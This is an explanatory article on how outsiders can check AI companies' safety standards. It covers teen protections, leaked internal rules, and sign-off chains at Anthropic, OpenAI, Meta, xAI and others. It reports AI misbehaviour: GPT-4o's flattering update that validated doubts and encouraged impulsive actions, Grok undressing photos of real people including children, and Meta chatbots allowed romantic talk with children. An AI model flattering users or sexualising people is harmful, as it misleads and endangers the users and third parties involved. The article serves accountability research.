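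Anthropic protects minors mainly by barring them from its own Claude app, which required users to be at least 18 when the constitution was published. The constitution still provides for minors, who may reach Claude through other companies' products. If there are signs that a user is a minor, Claude should lean towards answers suitable for that age, but it should not assume someone's age from inconclusive evidence. The written standards therefore give a 15-year-old who gets past the age limit less specific protection than they give one using ChatGPT.

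### A user who mentions suicide

When users may harm themselves, OpenAI says it aims to avoid helping with the act, calm the situation and guide the person to real-world support. If a teenager is at imminent risk, the chatbot should urge them to contact emergency services or a crisis line. In "limited high-risk situations", OpenAI may also alert a parent whose account is linked to the teenager's.

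OpenAI has not published a precise trigger for these alerts. When the technology site Engadget asked which conversations about eating disorders would set one off, OpenAI said only that any sign of possible "serious self-harm" could, according to the site's article *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*. The Youth AI Safety Institute created more than a dozen new teen accounts linked to parents and explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on each. No alert arrived within an hour, OpenAI's stated target.

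OpenAI replied that alerts work only after accounts have been linked for about three hours, and it added this to a help page. The testers had linked some of their accounts for less time than that, which weakens the result for those accounts, but they had linked others for longer. Parents also needed to know about the delay. A father who linked the accounts because he was worried about his daughter that evening could have been reassured when no alert came.

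Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should always direct users to emergency services or give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk, even if the business that built the product has told Claude to stick to another subject. Claude has to judge whether a mention of suicide indicates such a risk, since a nurse or a novelist may raise the subject for other reasons. Anthropic has also described a classifier in its own app that looks for signs that a user may need help and displays a banner with crisis resources.

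The table sorts these requirements by type.

| Company and user | Requirement | Type |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, under 18 | No romantic language; no first-person sexual or violent roleplay | Rule of behaviour, with no required success rate |
| OpenAI, under 18 | Automatic teen version, with sensitive content reduced | Design feature |
| OpenAI, mentions suicide | Don't assist, calm the situation, guide to real help | Aim |
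| OpenAI, under 18 and mentions suicide | Alert to a linked parent | Design feature with no precise public trigger |
| Anthropic, under 18 | No use of the Claude app | Condition of access |
| Anthropic, under 18 | Answers suitable for the user's apparent age | Aim |
| Anthropic, mentions suicide | Emergency referral or safety information when life is at risk | Rule of behaviour, with no required success rate |
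| Anthropic, mentions suicide | Banner with crisis resources | Design feature |

### Scores without a pass mark

None of these requirements sets a measurable level, such as the share of suicidal users whom the chatbot must refer to help, but OpenAI does publish measurements of how often its models comply with the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short test conversations covering 225 specific points in the Model Spec. Another OpenAI model grades each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the answer counts as compliant if the median grade is 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89%, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

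Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. The test doesn't give more weight to serious failures, so writing three haikus when asked for one counts as much as mishandling a crisis. The prompts are also simple, everyday requests that don't try to trick the model. The results are more useful for comparing models than for deciding whether any of them is good enough.

OpenAI's system cards give more specific figures but again set no minimum. For its report on the GPT-Live voice models, OpenAI tested them on prompts that the existing voice models had handled poorly. The larger new model scored 0.96 on self-harm, up from 0.89 for its predecessor, but its score on emotional reliance fell from 0.88 to 0.82. Readers can't tell whether 0.82 met any requirement. OpenAI also released GPT-5.1 while reporting that its Thinking version had got worse on self-harm prompts that included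 images, and that it was working on improvements.

Relative improvements are even harder to interpret, because the number of failures left depends on the starting rate. In 2025, after consulting more than 170 mental health experts, OpenAI reported that it had reduced responses that fell short of its desired behaviour by 65 to 80%. If 10% of responses had been poor before, 2 to 3.5% would still be poor, but if half had been, 10 to 17.5% would be. In 2026 OpenAI also made a relative claim about age limits, saying that GPT-6 Astra applied them "more consistently" than the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

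A company that must score 95% on its own test can make the test easier. An outsider can avoid this problem by setting both the test and the pass mark. The Youth AI Safety Institute requires 95% on each of five severe harms, and ChatGPT fell short on three of them after the teen version launched. It also missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that child psychiatrists had decided in advance were warranted. OpenAI never promised 95%, so these results don't prove that it broke a rule.

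### Meta's unpublished rules

A company's graders and contractors need more detailed instructions than the public sees. In August 2025 Reuters reported on one set of these instructions, Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which was more than 200 pages long. Meta used it to tell staff and contractors which answers to treat as acceptable when they built and trained its chatbots.

The document allowed a chatbot to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation. Its examples of acceptable answers included flattering remarks about a young child's body, although it barred describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. It also allowed a chatbot to argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to write false stories about public figures if it said they were untrue. According to the document, acceptable answers weren't necessarily ideal.

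According to Reuters, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta confirmed the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children, and a spokesman called them erroneous and inconsistent with its policies. Meta had not revised some other passages that Reuters raised, and it declined to share the new version.

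Two weeks later Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers, and to avoid romantic conversations with them. It also limited which of its AI characters teenagers could use. In January 2026 it announced it would suspend their access to all the characters while it built a new version.

After this case, a checker who sees a bad answer should consider whether the company's internal rules allow it. Someone who saw a Meta chatbot flirting with a child, and knew only that Meta's public policies prohibit sexualising children, would probably have concluded that a safeguard had failed, but the chatbot may have been doing what the internal rules allowed. Evidence that the right departments had approved the rules would not have helped, because they had approved the one that caused the problem.

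This is one leaked document, and it doesn't show that other companies have similar rules. But like Meta, OpenAI keeps some of the detail private. It says that the Model Spec leaves out some internal policy distinctions, but that the public text is fully consistent with the behaviour it wants. To confirm that consistency, an outsider would have to see the internal policies and the instructions that OpenAI gives to the people and models that grade answers.

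### Grok's image editor

Meta had an internal rule that contradicted its public one. xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, introduced a feature that made it easy to do what its published policy prohibited. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to alter photos other people had posted. Many asked it to undress women or put them in bikinis, and some of the pictures were of children. Grok posted the results publicly.

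xAI's acceptable use policy already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It extrapolated these totals from a sample of 20,000 images, so they are approximate, but the practice was clearly widespread.

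X first restricted Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could make sexualised images of real people, but subscribers still could. On 14 January 2026, X announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing for any user, including subscribers. Reuters reporters later tested Grok and still obtained sexualised images, in some cases after telling it that the person had not consented. Authorities in Britain, California and the European Union opened investigations.

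The policy had made users responsible for following its rules, and xAI had released an editor that didn't reliably stop them from breaking those rules. The rule on adults also had a gap, because a picture of a woman in a bikini may not be pornographic, and a user could humiliate her with one without clearly breaking the rule. The numerical limit in xAI's Risk Management Framework didn't apply to such pictures either. Anyone who had read only xAI's two published standards in December would have found a ban on the worst of these images, but no requirement to test the editor before release.

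### Why outsiders check these harms less

Outside checks have developed mainly around catastrophic risks. Anthropic's promised yearly compliance review covers only its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the laws in California and Europe that call for safety frameworks have a similar focus. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) describes the company's work with outside testers and government institutes mostly in connection with frontier models and serious risks. OpenAI also publishes usage policies and a Model Spec, but the document doesn't mention an outside check on whether the company follows them.

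Child-safety campaigners want evidence beyond OpenAI's own assurances. Meetali Jain of the advocacy group Tech Justice Law argued that nobody can hold OpenAI to its promises if it polices itself (So, 2026, *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens*). Another critic, Josh Golin, told Engadget that he wants to know how many chats OpenAI flags and reviews each day, how many people do the work, and how long they spend on each chat. Those numbers would show whether human review is a serious safeguard, and OpenAI could publish them without exposing anyone's conversations.

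The case for putting catastrophic risks first is that society may not get a second chance. A company can correct a chatbot's bad dieting advice after the first complaints, but it can't undo the release of a pathogen. Outsiders also need more help checking the gravest risks. Few people can judge whether a model would be useful to someone making a biological weapon, and those who can may need a version without its usual safeguards. Everyday harms are easier to check because anyone can open an account and ask about self-harm, and journalists and courts can investigate when something goes wrong.

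The opposing argument is that everyday harms are already happening and affect many more people. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT now has more than a billion weekly users, so the same share would be at least 1.5 million people a week. Everyday harms can also be irreversible, because some can end in death. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people.

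These harms are also harder to observe than the argument for priority assumes. The conversations are private, and a parent may read them only after a death. In practice anyone can test the products, but OpenAI's usage policies prohibit "unsolicited safety testing", so a researcher who tries it may lose their account. Some of the outside work also has ties to the industry. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* discloses that the institute's funders include makers of some products it evaluates, though the institute says it keeps full editorial independence.

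Because a catastrophe can't be undone, it makes sense to reserve scarce experts and the deepest access for the gravest risks. That doesn't justify leaving everyday promises unchecked, since most of those checks don't need the same experts. Testing whether a parent receives an alert, for example, takes two linked accounts, a few hours and the company's permission.

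## Sorting a standard's clauses by whether they can be checked

Safety standards mix promises that anyone can check with uncheckable ones. Before contacting the company or testing its product, a reader can separate the two by sorting each clause into one of four classes.

Outsiders can check some clauses using public pages, for example a promise to publish a report by a certain date. They can check others only with internal records, for example a promise to show a document to a certain number of employees. Some clauses depend on the company's own judgement, because they apply only if the company concludes, for example, that a new model is much more capable than the last one. The remaining clauses are aspirations, which the company could miss without breaking a promise.

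The easiest way to sort a clause is to try to describe a breach of it. If you can't, the clause is an aspiration. If the breach depends on what the company concluded, the clause belongs under judgement. Otherwise, the checker only has to ask where the evidence would be. Long sentences often need splitting first. For instance, Anthropic promises to disclose each redaction (removal of material) in the public version of a Risk Report, which is a duty, and says it will "aim" to justify each one briefly, which is an aspiration.

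### Ten clauses from Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is a good text to practise on because it contains all four classes.

| Clause | Class | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Public pages | Publication dates |
| Set the report's coverage date no more than 30 days before publication | Public pages | The two dates |
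| Publish a revised policy by the day it takes effect, and log the changes | Public pages | The policy page and both versions |
| Share full, unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees | Internal records | A distribution list or access log |
| Commission a third-party review of procedural compliance about once a year | Internal records | The contract and the reviewer's findings |
| Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections against known weapons | Internal records | Settings and test results for the filters over time |
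| Publish an analysis on releasing a model that it determines is significantly more capable | Company's judgement | Anthropic's own comparison of the models |
| Complete an external review if a Risk Report covers "highly capable" models and is "significantly redacted" | Company's judgement | Anthropic's conclusions on both terms |
| "Strive" to avoid weakening Roadmap goals simply because it can't achieve them | Aspiration | None, though former goals offer hints |
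| "Expect" to keep meeting its industry-wide recommendation on known weapons | Aspiration | None, though Risk Reports must discuss it |

The three clauses that outsiders can check all concern dates and publication, so confirming them would not show whether Anthropic's filters work.

The 200-employee rule matters because those employees can see whether the public version of a report leaves out something important. Outsiders can't count these employees, but they can ask Anthropic for the number and the date. The yearly review is harder to check than it looks, because Anthropic promises to commission it but doesn't promise to publish it, and the word "approximately" makes the deadline imprecise.

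Outsiders can test whether a company's filters are working, but only on their own accounts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report. During that time, a tester with an ordinary account would probably have found the filters working.

Under the external review clause, a model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. A report is "significantly redacted" if a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully assess whether they agree with it. That decision falls to the chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board. The trust can also request a review on its own initiative, so management doesn't fully control whether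 one happens.

With a clause of this kind, a checker can still ask whether the company reached a conclusion, when, and why, and the company should be able to answer. A well-informed outsider may also disagree with the company, as METR did about Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's promise about its Roadmap goals uses the word "strive." Anthropic keeps an archive of former goals with their original wording and target dates, so outsiders can see when it has changed or dropped one. But the clause is about Anthropic's motive, which outsiders can't see.

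The word "expect" makes this clause a forecast, so Anthropic wouldn't be breaking a promise if it turned out to be wrong. Anthropic adds that it can't guarantee success against attackers who keep adapting. When a clause only states an aim, outsiders can look nearby for a duty to report on it, such as Anthropic's duty to discuss this recommendation in its Risk Reports. It is easier to establish that a report is missing or evasive than that a company missed an aim.

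### Testing the interval clause

Anthropic described its February 2026 Risk Report as the first under version 3 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February. If the report came out that day, the next was due between 24 May and 24 August. Anthropic published the next one on 14 August, according to The Next Web, so it met the clause's deadline with at least ten days to spare. The report after that is due between 14 November 2026 and 14 February 2027, so its absence before the later date isn't a breach.

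The August report covered the period to 15 July, exactly 30 days before publication, which is the longest gap the coverage clause allows. The dates don't show whether the report included every model it should have as of 15 July. Checking that would require Anthropic's list of the models in use inside the company.

Anthropic can also meet both deadlines and still leave readers with out-of-date information. The newsletter writer thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month-old coverage date would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while. On 13 February 2027, the latest report could still be the one covering Anthropic's models as of 15 July 2026, seven months earlier. Anthropic also promises separate analyses between reports, but only when Anthropic itself finds that a model is significantly more capable or dangerous.

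### Scores for twelve companies

Researchers at SaferAI did a much larger desk exercise in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first released in December 2025 and later revised. They took their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance.

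For each criterion, a framework received 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A score of 0 meant that the company didn't mention the subject, 50% meant moderate detail with important gaps, and 100% meant the highest possible standard. Phrases such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". One researcher scored three of the groups and another scored governance, then two more reviewed all the results. The table shows the overall scores in the revised text, along with the scores for two of the governance criteria.

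| Company | Overall | Executive risk officer | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 75% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| G42 | 24% | 25% | 25% |
| Meta | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 50% |
| Amazon | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 10% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 25% | 0% |

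The median overall score was 18%. A framework that took the best treatment of each criterion from any of the companies would have scored 54%, so companies could improve a good deal by copying one another.

Scores for external audit were higher. G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, received 90% for promising annual outside audits of its compliance. Anthropic received 75% for its roughly yearly procedural review. OpenAI received 50% because it promised outside checks of its security controls and safeguards, but no audit of whether it follows the framework. Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each received 10%.

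These grades apply to documents and don't show what the companies do. A careful company that publishes little will score badly, and a careless one can raise its score by writing more. The researchers also graded whether a framework describes a process, without judging whether the process is any good. A company could earn marks for defining a capability threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model.

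The choice of evidence affects the ranking too. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind in this ranking, but another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, partly because it covers more than the framework. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, which is no longer in force.

Some individual scores are debatable. The researchers say no company set a measurable limit for its safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%, but xAI's limit of answering fewer than one in 20 restricted requests looks like one. The researchers published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can look up the ones they doubt.

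### Clauses that depend on competitors

A promise becomes harder to check when it depends on what other companies do. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says it could lower the safeguards it requires if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

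*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a similar clause from version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would add little to the overall risk if a competitor went ahead with weaker protections, so it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI and press the US government to regulate.

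In version 3.4, Anthropic can still argue that its models add little to a risk that other companies have already created. If it relies partly on this argument when industry-wide risk is high, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected the decision. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the trust must approve the report as well.

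Anthropic's duties can also become stricter depending on its competitors' progress and safeguards. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one, it promises to delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it promises to match or exceed their overall protection, and to delay until it can do so. It will also make a "significant effort" to match a competitor's much better safeguard if it could do so at similar cost, though not necessarily by delaying.

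Suppose that Larkfield, the imaginary chatbot company, adopts a clause like OpenAI's. Its filter used to stop 99 out of 100 test requests about nerve agents, and now stops 80. If a competitor's filter stops 60, Larkfield may have been entitled to relax its own. To find out whether Larkfield broke its promise, a checker now needs the competitor's test results, which Larkfield may not have either, and has to assess Larkfield's view of the overall risk.

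The duty to acknowledge the change is much easier to check. If Larkfield has weakened its filter and published no acknowledgement, it can't rely on the clause, whatever its competitor did. The same applies to OpenAI, so a checker should save dated copies of OpenAI's public statements about its safeguards and look for an acknowledgement whenever the safeguards appear to weaken.

When companies measure themselves against one another, their standards can all fall without anyone breaking a promise. Google DeepMind compares a model's dangerous abilities with those of "widely available" models, and Meta's strictest threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Under clauses like these, each release by a less careful company can make the next release easier to justify. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has pointed out that fixed thresholds could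 put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. That is a reason to have such clauses, but also to require companies to announce when they use them.

### Vague wording and unsettled science

Companies can reasonably defend loose wording. Nobody knows exactly which tests will reveal a dangerous ability in a future model or which safeguards that model will need, so a precise promise may turn out to be the wrong one.

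Anthropic's first policy provides some evidence for this. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported four shortfalls. It had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month limit. It had replaced the specified tests of autonomy without updating the policy, and had left out some basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. In one area, its tests weren't designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for, a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic said its methods couldn't yet confidently predict such a margin.

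Checking the three-month deadline, by contrast, takes no new science. Anthropic noticed that it had missed the deadline because the limit was precise. If it had promised only "regular" evaluations, it would have had no missed deadline to report. Anthropic objected that the three-month limit made teams put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing, and it extended the interval to six months. The new deadline is easier to meet and can still be checked.

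The results for the twelve companies also suggest that the defence covers only part of the vagueness. A framework combining the best elements of all the companies' frameworks would score only 39% on risk analysis. It would score 75% on governance, where the median company scored 20%. The researchers suggest that risk analysis for AI may need methods that don't exist yet, whereas companies can borrow governance practices from banking, aviation and nuclear power. Scientific uncertainty can explain why a company describes a threshold loosely, but not why it fails to name who decides whether a model has crossed it, or the date by which it will publish that decision.

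### Comparing versions

Because companies revise their standards often, a checker should sort the clauses of each new version and compare it with the old one. Official comparisons help, but they don't cover every update. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic's policy page offered a redline, a copy with the changes marked, for the current version 3.4. In May, Anthropic listed redlines for several smaller updates but none for versions 2.0 and 3.0, which changed much more.

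Change logs can leave out details that readers need. In the change log for its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic describes version 3.0 only as a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to its announcement for the reasons. Someone who read only the log wouldn't learn that the company had withdrawn the promise to pause that it made at the start of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Anthropic explains the change in the introduction to version 3.0.

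Without a redline, a checker can compare the two versions for weaker verbs, missing numbers and missing names. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* includes examples of all three from Google DeepMind. In the second version of its framework, DeepMind wrote that it "will" update a model's safety case through further testing, but in the third it wrote that it "may" do so "if deemed necessary". It replaced an example of AI research moving at twice its 2020–2024 pace with research "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", so a checker who could once have asked for a particular council's minutes now has to find out who met.

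The date of a change can matter as much as the wording. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final framework in August no longer had them. In the same revision, xAI dropped its commitment to have outside red teams test its safeguards and changed a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" to "we may notify". This sequence is a good reason to ask whether xAI changed the text to suit the model, though it doesn't prove that it did.

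A single update can loosen some clauses and tighten others. In version 3.4, Anthropic reduced the minimum audience for unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to 200 people, because some of the material was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. It also introduced the 30-day allowance for coverage dates, five weeks before it published a report that used all 30 days. But it tightened the policy by requiring itself to disclose redactions, which it said it already did. Anthropic's August Risk Report has a section on policy changes since February, which readers can compare with the log.

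Other changes are easy to miss because the new text contains no suspicious words. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to test its models comprehensively at points set by elapsed time and by growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency. The SaferAI researchers gave it 100% for this, and no other company specified both triggers. Version 3.4 has no compute trigger, only the schedule for Risk Reports and the analyses that depend on Anthropic's own findings. Outsiders can now check a publication date, but a reviewer with access to Anthropic's records no longer has a fixed point at which to check that testing happened.

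## Tracing who reviews a product and who signs off

Many clauses in a safety standard depend on the company's own judgment, so an outside checker has to find out who makes it. In a sign-off, named people approve a model or product for release and the company records their decision. The checker needs to know who can block a release, whether that person is also responsible for revenue, what record the company keeps, and how much of it the company publishes.

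### Anthropic: two executives decide

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company approves its Risk Reports. Company specialists assess the risks and write a draft. Other staff criticise the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence, and trusted outsiders usually comment too. The report and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether the company's development and release plans can go ahead.

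After approving a report, they must promptly send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with their decision and the internal comments. Anthropic set up the trust so that people with no financial stake in the company would choose most of its directors. Previously, under version 2.2, both bodies received decisions before the company moved forward, according to a comparison of company frameworks by the Future of Life Institute.

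The board and the trust have to approve a report only if it relies heavily on the risk from competitors' models. Anthropic doesn't specify who decides whether a report does. The officer makes the judgement calls on interpreting the policy, so may also decide this.

The policy also has no rule for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive, so it is unclear whether the officer can block a release that the chief executive wants. The chief executive is responsible for revenue as well as safety. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the officer's post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, so one of the people approving the models also helped lead their development. The officer has some influence over commercial decisions because the job includes reviewing major contracts for consistency with the policy.

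These steps lead to an approved report, but Anthropic can release several models between reports. To check a particular release, an outsider should ask for evidence that the officer approved it, since the officer must also approve "relevant model development or deployment decisions" based on the company's risk assessments. Anthropic doesn't promise to publish these approvals. If it starts using a significantly riskier model internally between reports, it must explain in the next Risk Report how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. A reviewer with inside access could compare this explanation with what the officer wrote at the time. Other readers have only the company's account, and Williams and Freund note that the Risk Reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

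### OpenAI: an advisory group without a veto

OpenAI's review of the gravest risks begins with automated tests. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes as a team of safety leaders from across the company. The group can either decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for slower, more thorough studies, such as laboratory trials.

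A second document, the Safeguards Report, lists the ways a release could lead to severe harm and the safeguards against each. It also describes how well the safeguards work, how much risk remains, and any limits of the evidence. After reading it, the group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or propose stronger safeguards or a narrower release. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the GPT-5 system card, the group concluded that GPT-5 Thinking had reached the High threshold. OpenAI's preparedness team then compiled the Safeguards Report, and outside testers tried to defeat the safeguards.

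The group's recommendation isn't binding. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also lets leadership decide without the group's participation, so the group can't delay a release by failing to reach a view. Leadership appoints the group's chair, who has the final say within the group, and its members, who serve one-year terms. OpenAI says the short terms bring in fresh perspectives, but they also mean that a member who repeatedly recommends delaying launches depends on leadership for reappointment.

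The board has more power, since it can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. In September 2024, OpenAI made the committee independent of management, under the computer scientist Zico Kolter, and said it could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. But the committee can only delay a release it knows about, and the framework gives it "visibility into processes" without requiring its approval for each launch. A checker should therefore ask whether the committee received the papers on a particular model before or after the launch.

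OpenAI promises to keep the reports that go to the advisory group, along with the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with some limits for very sensitive information. For major releases, the company publishes the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for going ahead, sometimes with redactions. It doesn't promise to publish the group's recommendation, so a reader of a system card may not be able to tell whether leadership followed the advice.

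Under its second framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI also writes down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgement. A reviewer who can see this document can check whether any of those conditions later occurred. The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, a subsidiary, oversees these risks for the European Union, so complete records for a European release should include that board's papers too.

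Even the people in the chain can be hard for outsiders to identify. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The names on the most recent Capabilities and Safeguards Reports might settle the question, which press statements can't. The steps above come from the April 2025 text and may all have changed too, since eWeek reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new one.

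### Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft

Google DeepMind's framework used to name three councils to review and approve the company's response when a model reached an alert threshold: its AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The company has since removed the names. Even when the framework included them, an outsider couldn't tell which council had to agree, because the list was introduced with "such as" and joined by "and/or". Google DeepMind has described its Responsibility and Safety Council as having two chairs, one of them the chief operating officer, whose job extends well beyond safety.

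Under Meta's 2025 framework, staff estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, and research and product teams review the results, joined if needed by a group from several disciplines. A leadership team then approves the release, asks for more testing or stops it. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear who belongs to this team. More reviewers don't necessarily make a review better, since several Meta departments had approved the chatbot rules that allowed romantic conversations with children. The institute also found that xAI doesn't explicitly define how it makes release decisions.

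Microsoft's February 2025 framework gives the final decision to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or their delegates. They receive the test results and a written recommendation, which must include an argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. To trace a release, a checker would need the name of the officer or delegate who accepted that argument.

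Microsoft also set up a joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI. In 2023 it said the board reviewed models above agreed levels of capability before their first release, under a process that dated from 2021. The board reviewed GPT-4, but Microsoft had already run small tests in India in 2022 that mixed answers from an early version of the model into its Bing search engine, without the board's prior approval. The New York Times reported the tests in 2024, after Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, spoke about them. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used OpenAI's models, then confirmed it and said the board had approved the tests later.

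The journalist Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the company's directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three changes to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. According to Hagey, the directors learned of the India tests when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway. Even directors can be mistaken about what a safety board has approved, so a checker should see the dated approval before accepting a company's statement that the board gave it. Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated their partnership in October 2025, so a checker should also ask whether the joint board still reviews releases, and which ones.

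The table summarises the review and sign-off chains that companies have published. Directors can usually overrule a chief executive, but the third column lists them only where the company's safety process includes that power.

| Company | Who decides | Who else can block | Does the decider answer for revenue? | Record | What the company publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and trust, if the case relies heavily on competitors' risk | The chief executive does | Risk Report, internal comments and decision | Risk Report, with redactions |
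| OpenAI | Chief executive or a designated person | The board | The chief executive does | Capabilities and Safeguards Reports, advisory group's decision and reasoning | Test results and reasons for release, sometimes redacted |
| Google DeepMind | An unnamed governance body | Not specified | Depends on the body | Safety case | Model cards and some framework reports |
| Meta | An unnamed leadership team | Not specified | Not specified | Assessment of remaining risk | Model cards and research papers |
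| Microsoft | Executive officers for AI governance, or delegates | The joint board, for the OpenAI models it covers | Not specified | Test results and written recommendation | Model documentation and transparency reports |

A chief executive who is responsible for revenue may still make careful decisions, and has the authority to enforce them. A safety officer with no commercial duties could be easier to ignore. But when one person has to weigh a delay against a sales target, the written reasons matter more, because they are the only way to see which took priority.

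### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On 2 May, OpenAI published an account of the episode, with unusual detail on how it had weighed conflicting evidence.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and training based partly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give to answers. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

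Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, and the results looked good. It also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers who had talked with the model at length said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't explicitly report flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases checked for it.

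OpenAI then had to decide whether its testers' impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good scores. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

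OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if it couldn't measure them precisely and the user trials looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for flattery, and let some users try updates early and comment on them. OpenAI had said little about this update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, but said it would announce subtle updates in future.

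A check of whether OpenAI followed its procedures might have found little wrong with this release, since the company had run the tests, consulted the experts and considered their doubts before deciding. The weakness was that it trusted figures on what users liked over the opinion of people whose job was to notice odd behaviour. The approval chain for severe harm was not much help either, because flattery isn't one of the dangers OpenAI tracks under its Preparedness Framework.

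Outsiders could confirm part of this account. Users had posted many examples of the flattery, and anyone could see the model change back. But outsiders couldn't read the testers' comments or see how many had objected, and OpenAI didn't name the person who made the decision.

### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

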